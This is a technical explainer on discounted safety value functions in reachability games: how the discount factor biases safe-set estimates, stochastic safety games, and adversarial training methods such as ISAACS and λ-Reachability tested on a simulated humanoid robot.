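Suppose an endless conveyor belt carries a switched-off robot towards a drop, one position per step. The margin is 1 on the belt and −1 after the fall. At k steps from the drop, the discounted value differs from the undiscounted value by 2(1 − γ^k). This error goes to zero at any fixed k as γ approaches one. But for any fixed γ below one, it approaches 2 as k grows, so positions far enough from the drop look almost perfectly safe.

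This can also happen in a bounded space. The system x' = 2x, with no players and margin 1 − |x| clipped at −1, is a crude model of a ball on a hilltop. At x = 0 the ball stays still and V = 1, but from every other position it eventually rolls away and V = −1. The discounted value is continuous for every γ < 1, so it is close to 1 near the top, and the largest error stays near 2.

But an error in the value can be large without affecting many states. In the hilltop example, the stopping form at γ = 0.9 labels the ball safe at a distance of 1/128 from the top but not at 1/64. At γ = 0.99, the mislabelled band is narrower than 10⁻²⁰, far too narrow for any grid or sensor to resolve. Because the distance doubles with each step, only a ball that starts very close to the top takes long to fall.

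Slower drifts require a discount factor much closer to one. If the disturbance in the corridor can push by at most 0.11 instead of 0.2, it exceeds the controller's push by only 0.01 per step. The cart still fails from every position, but from the centre it now takes 91 steps. At γ = 0.99 the stopping form gives the centre a value of about +0.06 and so wrongly labels it safe, whereas γ = 0.92 was enough to label it correctly with the stronger disturbance.

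There are two common ways to get uniform convergence. The first is to find one time limit τ that covers every state, so that the bound of Akametalu and colleagues applies to all of them at once. The second is Dini's theorem, which gives uniform convergence if the state space is closed and bounded, V and all the V_γ are continuous, and the V_γ only fall towards V as γ approaches one. The theorem does not apply to the hilltop because V jumps at x = 0.

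### Choosing γ from a time horizon

Start from the longest time to failure that matters, T. Suppose that the margin never exceeds a, and that within time T the disturbance can drive it to −b or lower from every state that the filter must reject. The stopping form is then negative at all these states if

exp(−λT) > a/(a + b), or equivalently λ < ln(1 + b/a)/T.

With a = b and T = 10 seconds, λ must be below 0.069 per second. This means γ must be above 0.9931 for steps of 0.1 seconds and above 0.99931 for steps of 0.01 seconds. Clipping the positive margins at a tenth of b raises the limit on λ to 0.24 per second, so γ only has to be above 0.976 for steps of 0.1 seconds.

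The discount factor γ = exp(−λΔt) depends on both the discount rate λ and the time step Δt. Shortening the time step at a fixed λ moves γ towards one but leaves the discounting per unit time as strong as before. Jiang and colleagues write that their discounted equation converges to the original continuous-time equation as γ approaches one. At their fixed sampling interval, however, the limit is the undiscounted discrete-time equation. To reach the continuous-time game, both Δt and λ must go to zero.

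If the disturbance can push the machine only slightly past the boundary, b is almost zero and no useful λ satisfies the condition. One remedy is to give every failure the same clearly negative score, as *λ-Reachability* does for one part of its safety signal. In the signs used here, that part is −1 if a thrown ball hits the humanoid robot and 1 otherwise. The other remedy is to use the corrected threshold, which is a(1 − exp(−λT)) for the stopping form. With λ at the limit for a = b, the threshold is half the range of positive margins. To lower it to a tenth of the range over 10 seconds, λ must be at most 0.0105, nearly seven times smaller than that limit.

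Longer horizons require more computation. With a = b and γ at its limit, cutting the error of a guess to a tenth takes about 3.3 updates per step of the horizon, or 332 updates for 100 steps. Hsu and colleagues found that starting deep Q-learning at γ = 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and the value function poor, so for most of their problems they started with a lower γ and raised it during training.

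Other parts of a method may also depend on γ. The theorem of Rao and colleagues requires the safety margin to be scaled by at least a minimum factor. This minimum grows about tenfold between γ = 0.99 and 0.999, and grows without bound as γ approaches one. A larger γ improves the safety side of their method but makes the scaling harder to handle.

*λ-Reachability* tries to avoid this coupling between accuracy and stable training. It evaluates a fixed policy by looking ahead a random number of steps n, continuing with probability q at each step (the paper writes λ for q). The target is the smallest margin over those n steps, and with probability δ^n the minimum also includes the network's estimate at the end. The solution is again at least V, and it is at most the expected smallest margin over the n steps. This upper bound approaches V at each state as q approaches one, so the solution does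 too.

The contraction factor of this update is the average of δ^n, which shrinks as q grows. It is about 0.5 when q and δ are both 0.99. For the certain failure 100 steps away, the solution is −0.46, whereas the stopping form with γ = 0.99 gives +0.27. The method is more accurate because it uses stretches of recorded trajectory that average 100 steps, instead of single steps.

In simulation with a humanoid on flat ground, the network trained this way labelled 0.21% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 49% for the stopping form with γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99. *λ-Reachability* attributes the gap to slow one-step updates. Its one-step variant, with q = 0, mislabelled 47%, and the paper treats this variant as undiscounted. But with q = 0 the equation is exactly the stopping form with γ = δ, so the comparison does not separate the effect of discounting from that of one-step updates.

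A longer look-ahead is not always better on real hardware. When the experimenters pushed a physical robot off balance, an average look-ahead of two steps gave 84% of the longest possible warning time, while one of 100 steps gave 81%. For thrown balls, whose paths are smooth and easy to track, two steps gave 49% and 100 steps gave 74%. The paper suggests that noisy body sensors make distant predictions unreliable and recommends an average look-ahead that matches the usual time to failure.

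## What happens to the limit when moves or dynamics are random?

The proof of the limit assumed that the two players' moves determine the next state. If the players choose moves at random, or the dynamics involve chance, the same starting state can lead to failure in one run and not in the next. We then want to know the probability of failure, which game theorists have a standard way of discounting.

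### Discounting the time of failure

Let T be the number of steps until the machine first enters the failure set. The attacker receives γ^T, or 0 if the machine never fails, and tries to maximise the expected payoff E[γ^T]. The value of this game is the discounted risk, R_γ. At γ = 1 the payoff is 1 if the machine ever fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is the probability of ever failing.

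The controller's payoff is 1 − γ^T. De Alfaro (2003), in *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus*, uses both payoffs and shows that the amounts the two players can guarantee add up to one. The controller's value S_γ = 1 − R_γ satisfies

S_γ(x) = min{ g(x), (1 − γ) + γ val E[S_γ(x')] },

where g is 0 in the failure set and 1 elsewhere. Here "val" stands for the value of a one-step game in which both players choose at the same time and may randomise. This is the shifted-margin equation with L = 1 and a margin that takes only two values.

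With this payoff, we can interpret 1 − γ exactly as the probability that the game ends at each step. The game is then still running at step T with probability γ^T, so E[γ^T] is the probability that the machine fails before the game ends. This interpretation is only approximate for the stopping form, because its margins can rise again.

Lloyd Shapley introduced games of this kind, with a chance of stopping at every step, in *Stochastic Games* (1953). He proved that they have a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, as Gimbert and Zielonka recount. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) describes these games, now also called Markov games, as still the standard model for theoretical work on multi-agent learning.

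Suppose a machine has a chance p of failing at every step, whatever anyone does. It will fail sooner or later, so its undiscounted risk is 1. Its discounted risk is

R_γ = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

For p = 0.001 this is 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.91 at γ = 0.9999.

*Discounting the Future in Systems Theory* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, 2003) defends this kind of understatement on the grounds that a bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. Discounting also makes the theory robust, because a small change in the system causes only a small change in the value. If the per-step failure probability p rises from zero to one in a billion, the undiscounted risk jumps from 0 to 1, while the discounted risk at γ = 0.99 rises to about one in ten million.

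The argument is convincing when 1 − γ is the real rate at which machines go out of service, but engineers usually choose γ to make training work. With 0.1-second steps, γ = 0.99 implies that a robot lasts about ten seconds on average.

### The hide-or-run game

A runner hides behind a small hill and wants to get home. A thrower has a single snowball. In each step both choose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice:

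| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner hides** | the snowball is gone, runner gets home | nothing changes |
| **Runner runs** | runner is hit and never gets home | runner gets home |

This becomes a safety game if "home" is the failure set, the runner is the attacker, and the thrower is the controller, who has to keep the runner out of home forever.

Let v be the discounted risk while the runner is hiding, and let p be the probability of running in the next step. If the thrower throws, the runner's expected payoff is γ(1 − p). If the thrower waits, it is γ(p + (1 − p)v). The runner's best p makes the two equal, which gives

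p = (1 − v)/(2 − v) and v = γ/(2 − v).

The second equation is v² − 2v + γ = 0, and its solution between 0 and 1 is

v = 1 − √(1 − γ).

| γ | Discounted risk v | Chance of running in each step | Chance of ever getting home against the best thrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The last column omits the discount. A runner who runs with probability p in every step eventually gets home if the thrower keeps waiting. The thrower's best response is to throw at once, which hits the runner with probability p. The runner can therefore guarantee getting home with probability 1 − p for any p above zero, so the undiscounted value is 1.

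No strategy for the runner achieves that value, though. If a strategy never involves running, the thrower can wait forever. Otherwise, there is a first step in which the runner might run, and a throw in that step hits with positive probability. As γ approaches one, the discounted values converge to the undiscounted value, but the runner's optimal strategies converge to "always hide", which may never get the runner home.

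The discounted value understates the controller's risk. At γ = 0.99 the thrower seems to have a 10% chance of keeping the runner out forever, but the true chance is zero. This error is larger than for failures at a known time. If failure is certain to happen in one step, its discounted risk is γ, so the error at γ = 0.99 is 1%. In hide-or-run the error is 10%, and reducing it to 1% requires making 1 − γ a hundred times smaller. The error scales roughly as √(1 − γ) because at γ = 1 the equation for v becomes (1 − v)² = 0, which has a double root, and a small change ε in the equation shifts a double root by about √ε.

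All this depends on each player choosing without seeing the other's move. In the Isaacs equation the controller, here the thrower, commits first. The runner would then hide from a throw, run when the thrower waits, and get home in a single step. The discounted risk would be γ, and neither player would need to randomize. If the runner had to commit first, the thrower would throw only when the runner ran, and the risk would be zero.

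### When the values converge

For games with finitely many states and moves, the limit exists even when both players randomise. Gimbert and Zielonka credit Bewley and Kohlberg with proving that the discounted values converge as the discount factor approaches one, and Mertens and Neyman with proving that the limit is the value of the game whose payoff is the long-run average reward. A reachability game fits this form if the reward is 1 at every step from the time the target is reached and 0 otherwise. De Alfaro also states directly, as a theorem from the 2003 work with Henzinger and Majumdar, that the discounted value converges to the highest probability with which a player can guarantee reaching the target, or staying out of it.

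Hugh Everett had studied the undiscounted game in *Recursive Games* (1957). *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2010) reports that Everett proved the reaching player can get within any ε of the value with a strategy that depends only on the current position. That strategy may have to change with ε, as it does for the runner. The avoiding player always has an exactly optimal strategy.

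Random dynamics alone do not cause this difficulty. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) covers finite games with random dynamics in which each player sees the other's moves. In these games, memoryless deterministic strategies that are optimal with discounting remain optimal in the limit.

A property that combines two goals may need two discount factors, and then the order of the limits matters. De Alfaro gives a formula that uses α in one set of states and β in another. Apply it to a robot that alternates forever between a charging dock and the floor, with β at the dock and α on the floor. The value w at the dock satisfies

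w = (1 − β) + βαw, so w = (1 − β)/(1 − αβ).

The value w is 0 if β goes to one first and 1 if α does. Both values are right, but the first limit measures whether the robot eventually stays at the dock for good, while the second measures whether it keeps coming back.

### How slow convergence can be

The main obstacle is patience, Everett's term for one divided by the smallest nonzero probability that a strategy uses. A runner who runs with probability 0.01 has a patience of 100. Hansen and colleagues show how patience limits the speed of convergence. Suppose a near-optimal strategy has patience l in a game with N positions. From any position where the opponent cannot rule out success, the player has a chance of at least l^(−N) of reaching the target within N steps. After kN·l^N steps, the probability that the game is still undecided is at most e^(−k). Discounting therefore has little effect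 if 1 − γ is far smaller than 1/(N·l^N).

Hansen and colleagues study a game in which Lucifer secretly picks a number from 1 to m and Dante guesses it. Dante escapes after N correct guesses in a row, but a guess that is too low sends him back to the start, and one that is too high makes him lose forever. The undiscounted value is always 1, so Dante can escape with a probability as close to one as desired.

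With N = 1 and m = 2 this is the hide-or-run game, where guessing 2 corresponds to running. For N = 1 and any m, their formula for the one-step game leads to a discounted value of

v = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/m).

With ten numbers to choose from, γ = 0.9999 gives only 0.60. To reach 0.99, 1 − γ would have to be 10⁻²⁰.

Longer games require γ to be much closer to one. After t sweeps, undiscounted value iteration gives the exact value of the game with a deadline of t steps. For a game that requires N correct guesses among m numbers, with N even, Hansen and colleagues prove that fewer than 2^(m^(N/2)) sweeps leave the computed value at or below 3m^(−N/2). With ten correct guesses between two numbers, about 4.3 billion sweeps still give a value below 0.1. Success after that many steps adds at most γ^(4.3 billion) to the discounted value, so γ must be within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of one before the discounted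 value can reach a half.

Strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves Dante's strategy against Lucifer's best reply, does not escape the problem. For seven correct guesses between two numbers, Hansen and colleagues obtained these values:

| Iterations | Computed value (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.102 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

They stopped there because ordinary floating-point numbers could no longer represent the strategies. Earlier work by Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen implies that a strategy worth more than 0.9 in this game needs probabilities with roughly 64 decimal digits.

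Hansen and colleagues also prove a doubly exponential upper bound, showing that (1/ε)^(m^O(N)) iterations are enough to bring the error down to ε in any finite game of this type. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) gives a doubly exponential upper bound on the patience that the avoiding player needs.

Value iteration can also be slow in games where the players see each other's moves. Hansen and colleagues cite an observation by Condon that it may need exponentially many sweeps. If a machine fails only after twenty unlucky coin tosses in a row, each attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of failure. A discount that ends the game after a hundred steps on average then leaves out almost all of the risk.

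A fixed deadline can give the runner a higher value than a discount. With n steps left in hide-or-run, the runner should run with probability 1/(n + 1), for a value of n/(n + 1). A deadline of 100 steps therefore gives 0.990, while γ = 0.99, which also allows about 100 steps on average, gives 0.90. A runner who knows the deadline can spread the risk of being hit evenly over the available time, but under a discount the game may end at any step, so the runner has to run sooner.

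Testing a fixed controller is much easier than solving the game. Hansen and colleagues note that once the controller's strategy is fixed, the opponent has an optimal reply that needs no randomness, and linear programming finds it efficiently. For example, the best thrower at γ = 0.99 throws with probability 1/11 in each step, and a runner who keeps hiding from this thrower will get home with probability one. An attacker trained against a fixed controller therefore doesn't have to learn tiny probabilities, but it does need a discount factor close enough to one for a late success to count.

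### Learned controllers that toss coins

With the average that Hsu and colleagues take over their random policies, the stopping form reads:

V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ max over π_u, min over π_d of E[ min{ g(x), V_γ(f(x, u, d)) } ].

Here π_u and π_d are the probability distributions from which the players draw u and d. Letting γ go to one does not always recover the undiscounted Isaacs equation, which has no average, although Hsu and colleagues write that it does.

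The matching game is a counterexample. Let the margin be 1 at the start, and afterwards −1 forever if the choices match and +1 forever if they differ. The controller can do no better than toss a fair coin, for an expected margin of 0, so the equation gives

V_γ = (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × 0 = 1 − γ.

This value is positive for every γ below one and approaches 0 as γ approaches one, so the starting state always passes the test V_γ ≥ 0. But half of all runs end in failure, and the undiscounted Isaacs value is −1. Moving γ closer to one cannot fix this error because it comes from the averaging.

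Randomizing the controller's actions cannot enlarge the worst-case safe set either, though it can improve the average result. If a random controller with finitely many moves is safe in every run, every action it might draw must be safe, so it could choose any one of them without randomizing.

The problem is probably small in the race-car tests of Hsu and colleagues. The car's dynamics satisfy Isaacs's condition, so a player gains little by hiding a move when the time steps are short. Their training also gradually reduces the bonus for random actions. Neither point shows that the problem is small for dynamics in which the inputs interact.

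### Expected margin and probability of failure

Even where averaging is what the designer wants, an expected smallest margin is not a probability of failure. Compare two controllers:

| Smallest margin in each run | Expected smallest margin | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 20% of runs, −1 in 80% | 1.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 in every run | 0.1 | 0% |

Training on the expected margin would favour the first controller. Rescaling the margin, which never affected the worst-case safe set, can now change which controller ranks higher. For example, clipping positive margins at 1 lowers the first controller's expected margin to −0.6 and reverses the ranking.

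With some additional information, a learned value does limit the risk. Suppose the margin never exceeds a, and every state in the failure set has a margin of −b or lower. For fixed policies and an exact solution of their averaged equation,

E[γ^T] ≤ (a − V_γ)/(a + b).

The proof starts in the failure set, where a − (a + b)E[γ^T] equals −b, which is at least V_γ. At any other state, V_γ is at most (1 − γ)a plus γ times the expected value of V_γ at the next state. Applying this inequality at each step gives the bound.

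With a = b, a value of zero shows only that the discounted risk is at most one half. Lowering the bound to 1% requires a value of at least 0.98a. The inequality bounds only the discounted risk, not the probability of ever failing. The machine that fails with probability 0.001 at every step is certain to fail eventually, but if its margins are 1 before failure and −1 afterwards, it has V_γ = 0.82 at γ = 0.99, which is above most thresholds a designer might choose.

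### Discounting a safe arrival

The same payoff is conservative when the controller is the player who wants to reach the target. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses it to train a backup policy that brings a machine to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. With discount factor β, the "safe-arrival" value is β^N if the machine reaches the region after N steps without failing first, and zero otherwise.

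When the policy and the dynamics are deterministic, the discounted value of any fixed policy, for any β between 0 and 1, is positive at exactly the states where the undiscounted value is 1. This is because a run either arrives safely after some finite number of steps N, so that its discounted value β^N is positive and tends to 1 as β does, or never arrives safely, so that both values are zero. The best possible value from a state is β^d, where d is the smallest number of steps in which a safe arrival is possible, so maximising the value produces the fastest safe recovery.

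Yun and colleagues prefer this payoff to reach-avoid margins because it doesn't depend on how the designer scales the margins. With margins, they argue, stable training needs a preliminary training phase and a gradual change of the discount factor. As with the scaled margin, the sign is exact but the values for distant targets are very small. These small values did not prevent learning in their vehicle test with three state dimensions. In the cross-section they examined, the learned policy recovered from 98% of the largest possible safe set, which they computed on a grid.

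The equivalence partly holds when the policy or the dynamics are random. Every successful run has a positive payoff, so the expected payoff is positive exactly when the machine has some chance of reaching the target. But even a one-in-a-million chance makes the expected payoff positive, so its sign no longer distinguishes reliable policies from ones that almost always fail.

Yun and colleagues do not include an adversary. An adversary with infinitely many moves to choose from could delay the arrival arbitrarily long and so push the payoff towards zero, even though the machine would always arrive. This cannot happen in a finite game. The values with a deadline converge to the undiscounted value, so a player who can guarantee some chance of arriving can also guarantee a positive chance within a fixed number of steps, which makes the discounted value positive too.

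## How is the discounted game trained with neural networks?

When each player has only a few moves, a neural network can be trained using the Isaacs equation almost exactly as written. In a 2021 experiment by Hsu and colleagues, one simulated car (the attacker) tried to reach a target while a second car (the defender) tried to catch it. Each car could turn left, turn right or go straight, so the network output nine values for every state, one per pair of moves. For each of the attacker's moves, the program took the value of the defender's reply that was worst for the attacker, and then it picked the best of these three values.

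With continuous inputs, this search quickly becomes too large. The race car in ISAACS has two control inputs, acceleration and steering rate, and five disturbance inputs, one for each state dimension. At ten settings per input, the search would compare ten million pairs of moves at every step. Hsu and colleagues therefore train networks to propose the moves. ISAACS has a critic that estimates the value, one actor that chooses the control and another that chooses the disturbance. They report a size of 69,634 parameters, compared with 91 million numbers in the grid solution. The reported size exactly matches two critics of the shape they describe.

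Training needs a simulator but no formula for the dynamics. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues assume only a black box that takes a state, a control and a bounded disturbance and returns the next state. They used adversarial training of this kind on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state dimensions. The ISAACS poster by Hsu and colleagues had listed this application as work in progress.

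### Before the game starts

ISAACS first trains each player separately. It trains the controller with no disturbance, then freezes it and trains a disturbance network to make the controller fail. Both stages use soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.

This order gives both players a competent opponent when the game begins. Almost any push defeats an untrained controller, so an attacker that began training against one would learn little about which pushes are most dangerous.

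The two players then play each other in simulation. Each episode starts from a random state and lasts up to 200 steps of 0.1 seconds. At every step, each player draws a move from its policy, and the simulator returns the next state x'. The program stores x, u, d, x' and the new margin g' = g(x') in a replay buffer, from which it later draws random batches for training.

The Isaacs equation compares all pairs of moves, including many that the current players would not choose. The buffer supplies some of these pairs. A recorded step correctly shows the result of playing u and d at x, even if both players have changed since.

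### One critic target, computed by hand

The Q-function of ISAACS leaves out the current margin, so Q(x, u, d) is simply the discounted value of the next state. The critic's training target is

y = (1 − γ) g' + γ min{ g', Q'(x', u', d') }.

This is the stopping form applied at x', with the maximum and minimum replaced by one pair of moves, u' and d', sampled from the current actors. Q' is the target critic, a copy of the critic whose parameters slowly follow the original's. Without it, every update to the critic would also shift its training target.

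Suppose the robot from the first example ends a recorded step 0.8 metres from the wall, still moving at 2 metres per second, so g' = 0.8. The controller proposes full braking, the disturbance proposes a full tailwind, and the target critic returns −0.2, which is the correct undiscounted value. With γ = 0.9,

y = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × min{0.8, −0.2} = 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10.

If the critic's estimate for the recorded step is 0.3, the squared error is 0.16, and the update lowers the estimate towards the target of −0.10. The target would be −0.19 at γ = 0.99 and 0 at γ = 0.8. With a target of 0, the robot would count as safe even though the wind can force it into the wall.

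The minimum immediately lowers any estimate above 0.8 to 0.8, but an estimate that is too low rises only slowly, through the first term.

Standard soft actor-critic also adds a bonus for random behaviour to the critic's target. ISAACS omits this bonus from the target, so the critic still outputs a safety margin, in metres for this robot.

The target computes the minimum over time explicitly, but the actors supply the maximum and minimum over moves. The critic therefore overestimates safety when the disturbance actor is weak and underestimates it when the controller actor is weak.

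### Two actors and one critic

Both actors learn from the same critic. The controller reduces the first of these losses and the disturbance reduces the second:

L_u = E[ −Q(x, ũ, d) + α_u log π_u(ũ | x) ]

L_d = E[ Q(x, u, d̃) + α_d log π_d(d̃ | x) ].

Each actor draws a fresh move, ũ or d̃, while the state and the opponent's move come from the replay buffer. Training adjusts the controller's parameters to raise Q and the disturbance's parameters to lower it. Many small adjustments replace the search for a maximum and a minimum.

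The terms with α are entropy terms. The logarithm is large when a policy concentrates on one move, so these terms reward each player for trying different moves. Suppose the controller can choose only between full braking, with Q = 0.1, and half braking, with Q = −0.1. At α_u = 0.2, the policy with the lowest loss still picks half braking 27% of the time. At α_u = 0.02, it does so about once in 22,000 choices. ISAACS gradually lowers both α's, so the players explore early in training and become more predictable later.

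The Isaacs equation defines the best control against the worst disturbance, but the controller's loss averages over the disturbances in the buffer. The controller therefore becomes robust only if the recorded disturbances are dangerous, and ISAACS has two ways of making them dangerous.

### Letting the disturbance respond

ISAACS updates the critic and the disturbance at every training step, but updates the controller only every τ steps. Between controller updates, the disturbance adapts to a fixed controller. This imitates the order max_u min_d, in which the controller commits first and the disturbance responds.

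The disturbance network takes the state as input but not the control, so its advantage comes from adapting to the controller's policy. Not seeing the control makes no difference against a nearly deterministic controller, because a disturbance network that has learned the policy can predict the control from the state. Early in training, when the controller is still quite random, the disturbance network can't predict the control reliably.

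A higher learning rate can also give the disturbance its advantage. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), this lets the disturbance stay closer to a best response while the controller changes slowly and, with suitable critic updates, supports convergence from nearby starting points under certain assumptions. The paper also notes that ISAACS learns which disturbance to apply from a set that the designer still has to define.

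*MADR* (2025), which proposes a rival method, objects that optimising the disturbance against a given controller makes the controller more conservative than a zero-sum game would. This objection is weak if the aim is a safety guarantee, because the lower value is defined to give the disturbance the advantage of optimising against a given controller, and under Isaacs's condition that advantage disappears in continuous time. *MADR* also warns that actor-critic training can be unstable or need too many samples in complex problems. This objection is stronger, because the critic must evaluate two policies that both keep changing.

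### A leaderboard of past opponents

A single disturbance network tends to attack in one way at a time. The controller can learn to defeat that attack while forgetting how to handle an earlier one, much as the players in the matching game respond to each other in a cycle. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard of past disturbance networks and another of past controllers.

At the start of each episode, the program draws an opponent for the current controller from the disturbance leaderboard. After each round of training, it adds the current versions of both players to their leaderboards. Every new pairing then plays several games, and the program records how often the controller fails. It ranks each network by its results against all networks on the other board. If a board exceeds its capacity, the program removes the network with the worst record.

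Past controllers take no part in the training episodes, but they make the ranking stricter, because a disturbance that defeats only the latest controller ranks below one that defeats them all.

The chance of drawing a disturbance is proportional to exp(m), where m is its total win rate across all controllers. Three disturbances with m values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 would appear in about 45%, 30% and 25% of the episodes. The mixture is broad because, when m lies between 0 and 1, the strongest disturbance appears at most about 2.7 times as often as the weakest.

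The word "total" could also mean a sum. Over ten controllers, the same three disturbances would then score 8, 4 and 2, and the strongest would appear in 98% of the episodes. The controller would train mostly against that disturbance, whereas under the first reading it trains against a variety of them.

The leaderboard approximates the requirement that one control policy withstand every disturbance policy. It can include only disturbance policies found during training, so a controller that beats all of them may still lose to a new one.

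### Raising the discount factor

According to *λ-Reachability*, training with the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues raises γ to one along the way. Hsu and colleagues do not give the values of γ or τ for ISAACS, but their earlier reach-avoid paper contains an explicit schedule:

γ = min{ 1 − 0.2 × 0.5^⌊20j/T⌋, 0.999999 }.

Here j is the number of updates so far, T is the planned total, and the brackets round down to a whole number. The gap between γ and 1 starts at 0.2 and halves after every 5% of training. They trained the example of the point that moves steadily upwards for 12 million updates, so the gap halved every 600,000 updates.

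The last column of the table gives the distance at which a certain success starts to count as a failure, if the margins are −1 before arrival and 1 afterwards:

| Training completed | γ | Success counts as failure from |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 4 steps away |
| 5% | 0.9 | 7 steps away |
| 25% | 0.99375 | 111 steps away |
| 50% | 0.9998 | 3,549 steps away |
| 90% | 0.999999 | about 693,000 steps away |

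In a pure safety game, a state from which failure is inevitable looks safe at the same distances from the failure. Detecting a failure at the end of a 200-step ISAACS episode from the first step would require γ above 0.9965.

A low γ also makes it hard to choose between actions. Suppose one action leads to failure in 100 steps and another never does, with margins of 1 before failure and −1 afterwards. At γ = 0.99 their values differ by 0.73, which a network can learn. At γ = 0.9 they differ by 0.00005, far less than a network's usual error, so the controller cannot reliably pick the safe action.

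If γ is too close to one, errors last too long. In the earlier example, the critic gives a value of −0.3 to a robot switched off 2 metres from the wall. The discount corrects a fraction 1 − γ of this error per update, and the target critic takes on only part of each correction. In their reach-avoid runs, Hsu and colleagues moved the target critic 1% of the way towards the trained critic at each update. At that rate, even if the trained critic fits its target perfectly, the error takes about 100/(1 − γ) updates to shrink to roughly a third of its size. That is 1,000 updates at γ = 0.9, 10,000 at 0.99 and a million at 0.9999.

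*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes the same mechanism in grid computations, where discounting removes the effect of an incorrect initial guess on the value over a longer time horizon. This takes longer when the discount is weaker.

Hsu and colleagues got poor results when they started at γ = 0.99, but in another experiment, with the upward-moving point, they fixed γ at 0.9999 for only 400,000 updates and the controller reached the target more often than controllers trained on a sum of costs. A likely reason is that the point can never return to an earlier position, and the episode ends when it hits the outer boundary. A wrong estimate therefore cannot persist by feeding back into itself through a loop, as it can for a robot that stands still.

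A good starting guess can also speed up the computation, as *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) notes. For the car, lunar lander and two-car problems, Hsu and colleagues fitted the network to the margins before starting reinforcement learning.

The other settings in their runs changed along with γ. The share of random moves fell from 95% to its minimum of 5% within the first 30% of training, when the schedule had γ at about 0.997. The network therefore learned about the most distant events mainly from the moves it rated highest. An event that those moves rarely lead to may never affect the value, even if γ is high enough for it to count.

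Feng and colleagues use finite time windows, which need no schedule. Their optional discount takes the form of the scaled margin. Because the windows are finite, a safe state can keep a clearly positive value. For example, a robot at rest 2 metres from the wall, with 100 steps left and γ = 0.99, has a value of 2 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.73.

### Targets that look further ahead

A one-step target carries news of a failure back by a single step per update. The random look-ahead of *λ-Reachability*, a method without an adversary, can carry it many steps at once. With q again standing for the paper's λ, the number of recorded steps n has a geometric distribution:

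P(n = k) = (1 − q) q^(k−1).

Its average is 1/(1 − q), or 100 steps at q = 0.99. The target is

y = min{ g_t, g_(t+1), ..., g_(t+n−1), b },

where b equals the network's estimate at step t + n with probability δ^n. Otherwise b is a number above every margin, which has no effect on the minimum.

Suppose the recorded margins are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, and an untrained network outputs 0.6 everywhere. With γ = 0.99, the one-step stopping form has a target of 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.603, so the network's estimate barely changes. With n = 3 the new target is 0.4. With n = 5 it is −0.3, and the network's overestimate no longer matters.

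Bootstrapping introduces bias because the network trains on its own estimates, and longer targets reduce this bias. At γ = 0.99, up to 99% of an error in the next estimate can carry over into the one-step target. With q and δ both at 0.99, at most about half carries over into the multi-step target on average.

They also reduce the bias from discounting. In *λ-Reachability*, the result becomes optimistic only when a look-ahead stops before the failure and the program does not use the network's estimate. If the program never used the estimate, a failure k steps away would have weight q^k, and for a margin that never rises, the result would be as optimistic as the stopping form with γ = q. The method therefore needs bootstrapping to link one look-ahead to the next.

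Experiments with a simulated humanoid on flat ground are consistent with this. The share of unsafe states that the network labelled safe rose from 0.21% at δ = 0.99 to 7.76% at δ = 0.9 and 17.54% at δ = 0.5.

Recordings end, so the program limits n to 200 steps or the end of the recording, whichever comes first. With q = 0.99, the 200-step limit alone lowers the average look-ahead from 100 to about 69 steps. A 50-step limit lowers it to about 23, but the share of mislabelled states on flat ground rose only to 0.22%. *λ-Reachability* acknowledges that cutting recordings short can bias the value, and leaves measuring this bias to future work.

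As in value iteration, training starts from a high guess. The network initially gives every state a value of 2, which means safe in the sign convention used here. The program also trains two networks and uses the higher of their estimates at the end of each look-ahead. The higher estimate is the less cautious one, but using it stops a single false alarm from spreading backwards through the minimum.

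### Results on a humanoid robot

The test robot was a Unitree G1 humanoid, simulated with 37 joints. It counted as failing if its body dropped below 0.2 metres above the ground or tilted by more than 45 degrees. The experiments used flat ground, rough ground with slopes and stairs, and flat ground where the simulator launched a 50-gram ball at the robot every three to five seconds from 2 to 5 metres away. The value network took 123 to 310 numbers as input, including a height map on rough ground.

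The experimenters first trained a walking policy and then fixed it. They ran 2,048 copies of the robot for 1,000 steps each, with a random event at the start of each episode that pushed the robot towards failure. The table gives the share of unsafe states that each value network labelled safe:

| Training target | Flat | Rough | Balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.99 | 0.21% | 6.49% | 6.12% |
| q = 0.95 | 0.38% | 9.23% | 9.15% |
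| q = 0.5 | 31.91% | 45.45% | 48.02% |
| q = 0 (one step) | 47.42% | 60.17% | 59.63% |
| Stopping form, γ from 0.9 to 0.99 | 49.31% | 59.68% | 60.47% |
| Full recordings, supervised | 0.09% | 2.71% | 2.05% |

The stopping form gave only about 22% of the longest possible warning time in all three tasks, while q = 0.99 gave 98% or more. The supervised network learned directly from the smallest margin in the rest of each recording. It had the fewest false-safe states, but it depends on recordings long enough to show whether the robot eventually fails. The evaluation has a similar weakness because it assumes that a robot still safe at the end of an episode stays safe.

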